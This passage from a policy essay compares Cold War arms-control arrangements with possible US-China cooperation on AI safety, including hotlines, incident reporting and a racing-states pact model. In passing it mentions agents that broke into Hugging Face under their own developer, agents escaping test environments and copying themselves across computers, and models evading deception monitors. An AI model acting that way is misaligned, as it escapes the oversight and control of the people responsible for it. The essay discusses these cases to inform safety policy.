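Researchers in the two countries have worked together more steadily than their governments. Stanford University's annual survey of AI found in 2023 that the number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. It was two and a half times the number for China and Britain, the pair of countries with the next most joint papers. But the number of American-Chinese papers grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth since 2010. These figures cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, but in safety research, too, Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors are Chinese.

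Joint papers show that scientists can cooperate while their governments compete, but they are weak evidence of what the governments could do together. The researchers usually intend to publish, so they choose subjects that involve no state secrets. Many work at universities and have no access to frontier models. Their work can improve methods that everyone uses, but neither government can learn from it what the other's most capable models do.

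Unofficial dialogues come closer to policy. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, military experts and scientists since 2019. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, an account by Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS, describes a recent meeting where they worked through scenarios about AI threats from non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima. Participants can test ideas in such meetings without committing their governments. This meeting followed the Lima agreement, so it is not evidence that unofficial talks produced that agreement.

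Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, mainly brings together prominent scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These limits are much more specific than those their governments have agreed on, perhaps because the participants did not have to enforce them or decide what to do if one country was ahead.

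Government safety institutes could connect this technical work with the official talks, but the American and Chinese institutes have so far done little of it together. When the United States and its partners launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, China was not among the ten members. In early 2025 China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several existing organisations. CAISI, the American institute, has published evaluations of Chinese models, but it tested them as a rival's products. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions could handle the technical side of the incident channel. That would give CAISI's staff and their Chinese counterparts a reason to speak regularly, and they could start with accidents that are already public.

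## Which past arrangements could work for AI

Most proposals for cooperating with China on AI borrow from the Cold War. Some people want the United States to publish its safety methods, as it did with the idea of coded locks for nuclear warheads. Others want something like the nuclear hotline, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is a start. The most ambitious proposal is modeled on the bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power. All of these arrangements relied on conditions that may not hold for AI.

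### Publishing safety methods

Jason Matheny, who ran the American intelligence agencies' research arm and later RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defence. In 2021, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended building features into advanced autonomous weapons to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them. The full version of the chapter adds that the United States could, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia and China to keep such weapons from spreading or escaping control, though NSCAI did not say how to judge what was appropriate.

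A lock of this kind suits a weapon better than an AI model. A warhead lock works because it sits deep inside an object that is hard to open. A model is a file, and anyone with a copy can delete the password check or retrain the model until it ignores its safety training. The lock would have to be in something harder to alter, such as a drone's electronics, the chips that run the model, or a company's servers. A lock also stops only unauthorized users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being run by their own developer, so a password would not have stopped them. Developers need ways to limit what an agent can access and to detect when it goes beyond its instructions.

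Ding found that the United States could share a simple lock as an idea, while complex devices needed close contact between scientists. By that standard, some AI safety methods are much easier to publish than others:

| Method | What a developer can publish | What the receiver still has to learn | Contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requiring two people to approve any copying of a model** | The whole rule | Very little | None |
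| **Isolating agents during tests** | Designs, code and known escape routes | How to fit the design to its own network | Little |
| **Training a model to refuse dangerous requests** | The method and sample data | Which settings work on its own model | Some |
| **Monitoring an agent for deception** | The general design and results on open models | How its own models evade the monitor | Close |
| **Guarding a model against theft** | General standards | Which weaknesses real thieves have exploited | Close, and risky for both sides |

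McNaughton could only describe a lock in a speech, but an AI laboratory can release working code and a small model to practise on, so outsiders can repeat its experiments without its help. More AI methods are therefore "simple" in Ding's sense than their technical difficulty suggests. Monitoring for deception is one important exception. A monitor that catches one model's deceptions may miss another's, and a laboratory that wants help with this has to show an outsider how its model misbehaves.

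Publication can also reduce the fear of hidden flaws. In 2001 the American government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher designed by two Belgians, after a competition in which anyone could try to break the candidates. People around the world use it without having to trust the American government, because so many experts have tried and failed to break it. In 2014 the agency that ran the competition withdrew a different standard, a random-number generator that cryptographers suspected American intelligence had weakened on purpose. Outsiders could spot the problem because the design was public. Instructions and code for building an AI monitor would be open to the same scrutiny, unlike a finished monitor.

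One-way release needs no agreement or inspectors, so the United States could begin immediately. But it would get nothing in return and couldn't take back what it released. One-way release is a good choice for a rule about copying models, but a bad one for a training method that would also improve a rival's products.

The two countries would have to build relationships before using methods that need close contact. AI researchers could meet unofficially, as in the nuclear security dialogue that NTI co-hosts, and start with models that are already public. But the people who know most about frontier models work for competing companies, which may be as reluctant as governments to let them talk.

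### Warning a rival about accidents

RAND suggests that the United States may be safer discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting with China than cooperating on technical matters. The United States and the Soviet Union had several arrangements for warning each other, which worked in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | What triggered a message | Who handled it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | A leader's decision to send one | Translators and operators on duty day and night, at the Pentagon on the American side |
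| **Accidents agreement, 1971** | A nuclear accident or unexplained event that could lead to war | The hotline's staff, for urgent messages |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972** | A dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft, or a planned exercise | Naval attachés, with a yearly meeting of officers |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987** | Events on an agreed list, such as missile launches | Permanent centres in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry |

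The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, during which American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave translators an exact text to work from and leaders time to think. The operators sent each other test messages every hour, so they would have noticed quickly if the line had failed.

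Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war. In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, and Carter said publicly that this was false. A hotline lets leaders communicate quickly, but it doesn't help them judge whether a message is true.

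Under the 1971 agreement, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. In October 1986, Gorbachev sent Reagan the kind of message the agreement was meant for. Within about a day of an explosion and fire on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda, he told Reagan about the accident and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

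Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union told the other about false alarms in 1979 and 1983. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because test data had got into the live system. The Soviet leadership learned of it from the press, and Brezhnev sent Carter a complaint. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty judged the report to be a mistake, and the Soviet government kept the episode secret for years. Each government could reason that it had caught the error in time, so there had been no risk of war to report. If an AI agreement covered only incidents threatening national security, governments could use the same reasoning to avoid reporting similar errors.

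The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with behaviour that both sides could see. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns at passing ships, and to use a common set of signals. They also gave three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers reviewed complaints at a private meeting each year, and the meetings continued through most of the early 1980s, when relations were bad. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

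NSCAI proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model, with rules for how autonomous military systems should behave around each other. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which in certain situations would stop a system from escalating a conflict until a person intervened. Such an agreement seems practical for drones and robot ships, because each side could see whether a foreign drone kept its distance without knowing how its software worked or whose was better. NSCAI also wanted weapons to keep records that their makers could not fake, which would help a state show that a collision had been a malfunction. But the agreement would do little about agents on computer networks, which are much harder to identify.

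The risk reduction centres of 1987 were for routine messages, which is probably why they were used so much more. Staff filled in standard forms and sent them without a decision from their leaders. Under the New START treaty of 2010 alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia stopped sending those in 2023, but said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement. The two countries had also agreed in 2013 to use the centres for serious computer incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about its interference in the American election, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether the warning had any effect.

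China has less of a record to build on. Its leaders have had a direct line to Washington since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call even though the lines were working. Chinese officials seem to have been unwilling to talk before their leaders had settled on a position, or while a call might look like a concession. A permanent centre that sends standard notices would suit China better than a telephone line, since a duty officer could send a notice without deciding who was to blame.

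The gap between the two countries would hardly matter to such a centre for AI, because either side can cause an accident and report it. But the Soviet and American governments owned the weapons they reported on, whereas governments today depend on private companies to tell them about AI accidents. Speed is also a problem. Cutting the delay from 12 hours to a few minutes was a huge improvement in 1963, but an AI agent can copy itself to many computers in a few minutes, so the first notice might have to go out automatically, before anyone has confirmed the facts.

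The choice of what triggers a report would matter most. If the trigger is "an agent has left its test environment and entered a computer in the other country", staff can establish from logs whether that has happened. If it is "a serious incident", an official has to judge what counts as serious, and will often have a reason to decide that an incident doesn't. The more specific wording would produce many trivial reports, but these would keep the staff in practice.

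### Atoms for Peace

A warning system asks neither side to give up anything it wants. Nuclear energy provides the main example of a bargain that did.

From 1946 to 1954, the United States kept its nuclear technology to itself, a policy Acton calls "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to put nuclear material to peaceful use. Congress loosened the law the following year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The United States began to supply reactors to other countries on condition that they used them peacefully and accepted monitoring, a policy Acton calls "develop and disseminate".

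The IAEA's inspectors work rather like auditors. They compare the amount of uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, entering an enrichment plant with the amount leaving in the product and the waste. If the totals don't match, the operator may have diverted some. The agency looks for losses of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurements are never exact and inspectors can check only samples, so their conclusions are statistical.

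The bargain failed early with India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the exchange more explicit, though India never joined it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the text in 1967, and the final treaty obliges its members to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible.

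It is unclear how much help with civilian nuclear technology, offered under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limited the spread of nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them and only nine have them, but many of the others are protected by a nuclear-armed ally, which may be why they abstained. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, doubts that the treaty was a bargain, because the United States had not committed itself to help states that gave up the bomb and did help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to getting other governments to accept the treaty, whatever Washington intended. Their argument is persuasive about the negotiations, but it is weaker evidence that the help kept countries from building weapons.

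The statistical evidence is mixed. Several studies find that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these, by Fuhrmann, also finds that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Both findings can be true, since help makes a bomb easier to build while membership raises the penalties for trying. The treaty finding may also reflect that governments with no interest in a bomb were the most willing to sign.

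Some suppliers have shared the benefits of a technology while keeping its design secret. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, supplied centrifuges to enrichment plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so the operators never learned the secret parts of the design. An AI company does something similar when it sells access to a model that stays on its own servers. The United States could offer Chinese hospitals or scientists this kind of access in return for limits on dangerous research. But customers can use the model's answers to train their own models, whereas a centrifuge operator can't use enriched uranium to copy the centrifuge. The seller can also cut customers off at any time.

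### A pact between racing states

The nuclear bargain was between the states that had the bomb and many weaker ones. Stafford and Trager's paper, which they call preliminary, examines whether the leading and trailing states in a technology race could make a similar deal.

In their model each state has a stock of AI discoveries, and the leading state has *G* more than its rival. Each round goes like this:

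1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident costs both states λ.
3. If a discovery goes beyond anything either state has reached before, there is a probability θ that it is the decisive breakthrough. The race then ends. The winner gains τ in every later round and the loser loses κ.
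4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share. These cause no new accidents, because it has already tried them out.

Each ordinary discovery also gives a state a payoff of α per round if only that state has it, or α/2 if both states do.

Under the pact, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leading state makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one, so the gap between them stays at *G*. The leading state keeps the breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the pact, both can go back to racing and never cooperate again.

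In one of the paper's examples, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. Accidents cost each state an average of 0.25 per round for every state doing research, and each round counts for 95 per cent of the one before. The leading state is tempted to keep a discovery that it owes its rival. This would earn it an extra 0.45 in every future round, worth 0.45/0.05, or 9, in total. But it would start a race that the leading state might lose and that would cause more accidents. The trailing state is tempted to start that race itself. How tempted each of them is depends on the trailing state's chance of winning, which follows from the numbers above:

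| Gap (*G*) | Trailing state's chance of winning an open race | Trailing state keeps the pact? | Leading state keeps the pact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 12% | Yes | No |

The pact holds only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the trailing state has too good a chance of winning to give up. At 3 or more, the leading state is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, the pact can hold at more than one gap.

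The effect of the gap between the two states depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a state that is far enough behind gives up without any pact, so a wide gap is safe. If they are worth more but accidents are very damaging, the leading state may keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop its rival from experimenting. If they are worth too much, the pact fails at every gap. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the pact hold. When the loser of the race in the example loses only 1 per round instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap, because the leading state no longer fears a race enough to keep sharing.

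Paying a rival to stop racing works in some cases, but it can fail where sharing discoveries would succeed. If the leading state pays cash, it keeps its discoveries and the gap grows. Eventually the rival is too far behind to race, and the payments stop. Anticipating this, the rival starts racing before it is too late, and the leading state, expecting that, stops paying even earlier. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem by keeping the rival close enough to be a threat. This solves the commitment problem only until the breakthrough, because after that the trailing state has no threat left.

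The pact can sometimes survive without inspections. In one version of the model, the trailing state can do research in secret but may choose not to, because research costs money, an accident would expose it, and the breakthrough may be a long way off. In another version, the trailing state can't see what the leading state has discovered, so the leading state promises to hand over one discovery every set number of rounds. Bad luck can end this pact, because a leading state that has found nothing new may have nothing to hand over, and its rival can't tell this from cheating.

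### Would the pact work for AI?

Nobody can convert a lead of six to nine months into a number of discoveries, so we can't use the model to tell whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size for cooperation. The model's conditions are easier to check, and several of them match the facts poorly.

Ordinary advances in AI are worth a lot of money, which makes a race more likely in the model, whatever the size of the gap. To give up the race, the Chinese government would also have to tell DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies to stop their most advanced research, and accept that the United States would reach any breakthrough first. A government that expected to be dominated afterwards would put its loss far above the 4 in the example, and would give up only if it were much further behind.

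The leading state must also have something it can withhold. Chinese companies already get many older American methods from published papers and from the answers of American models, without promising anything. Chips are a better candidate. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of sharing. Trump's willingness to sell China "older chips" resembles the pact's rule of handing over older discoveries, except that he has not asked for restraint in return. But unlike reactor fuel, chips don't get used up, so a state that broke the deal could keep running the ones it had for years.

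Even a successful pact would leave the leading state racing at full speed and still able to cause accidents, so it would do little for someone who mainly fears that an American company will lose control of its own system. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which a trailing state might prefer to racing or giving up.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

| | Nuclear technology | Smallpox vaccine | Crewed spacecraft, 1975 | Frontier AI |
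|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Mostly states, or companies they license | State health services and laboratories | State agencies | Private companies |
| **Ease of copying** | Hard, and enrichment costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Moderate, but quality was a problem | Very hard | Easy for anyone with the file, though running it takes chips |
| **Speed of change** | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |
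| **Visibility** | Large plants and material that inspectors can weigh | High | Launches visible to all | Large data centres visible, software and small sites not |
| **Commercial value** | Moderate | Low | Low | Very high |
| **Separating safety from capability** | Possible for locks, hard for advice on warhead design | Complete | Possible for docking equipment | Possible for incident reports, hard for training methods |

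This table gives critics a strong case that the historical comparisons are misleading. The nuclear system depends on scarce material that always has a physical location. When someone copies a model, the original stays where it was, so an inspector has no missing quantity to look for. NSCAI called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" for this reason. Governments also ran the nuclear programmes, so a president could order his own laboratories to carry out what he had promised. Unlike a warhead, which does nothing until someone fires it, an AI agent can go wrong during ordinary work.

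The nuclear system has itself struggled with private technology. In 2012 American regulators licensed a plant where GE Hitachi planned to enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might be easier to hide than centrifuges. According to Acton, no part of the government assessed whether this could help other countries build bombs. The company's own assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. If officials neglected this question for a technology they had controlled since the 1940s, it is hard to be confident that they will ask it about every new AI model.

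Past arrangements depended on different features, so AI's differences from earlier technologies do not rule all of them out. The IAEA needs material it can count, but the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea needed only captains who could see each other. Governments can change private ownership by law, and they already require airlines and power stations to report accidents. Rules about what an AI agent may do, such as whether it may enter a foreign network, would also stay useful longer than limits on how powerful a model may be. Advanced chips are scarce and countable, so inspectors could audit them even if they cannot audit models.

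This reply works well for incident notices and for simple methods that a state can publish. It works much less well for trading benefits for restraint, which would require the United States to withhold something China can't copy and China to shut down its companies' most valuable research. Chips might meet the American requirement as long as China cannot make enough good ones itself. The Chinese requirement has no close precedent, because no state that was second in the nuclear race agreed to stop.
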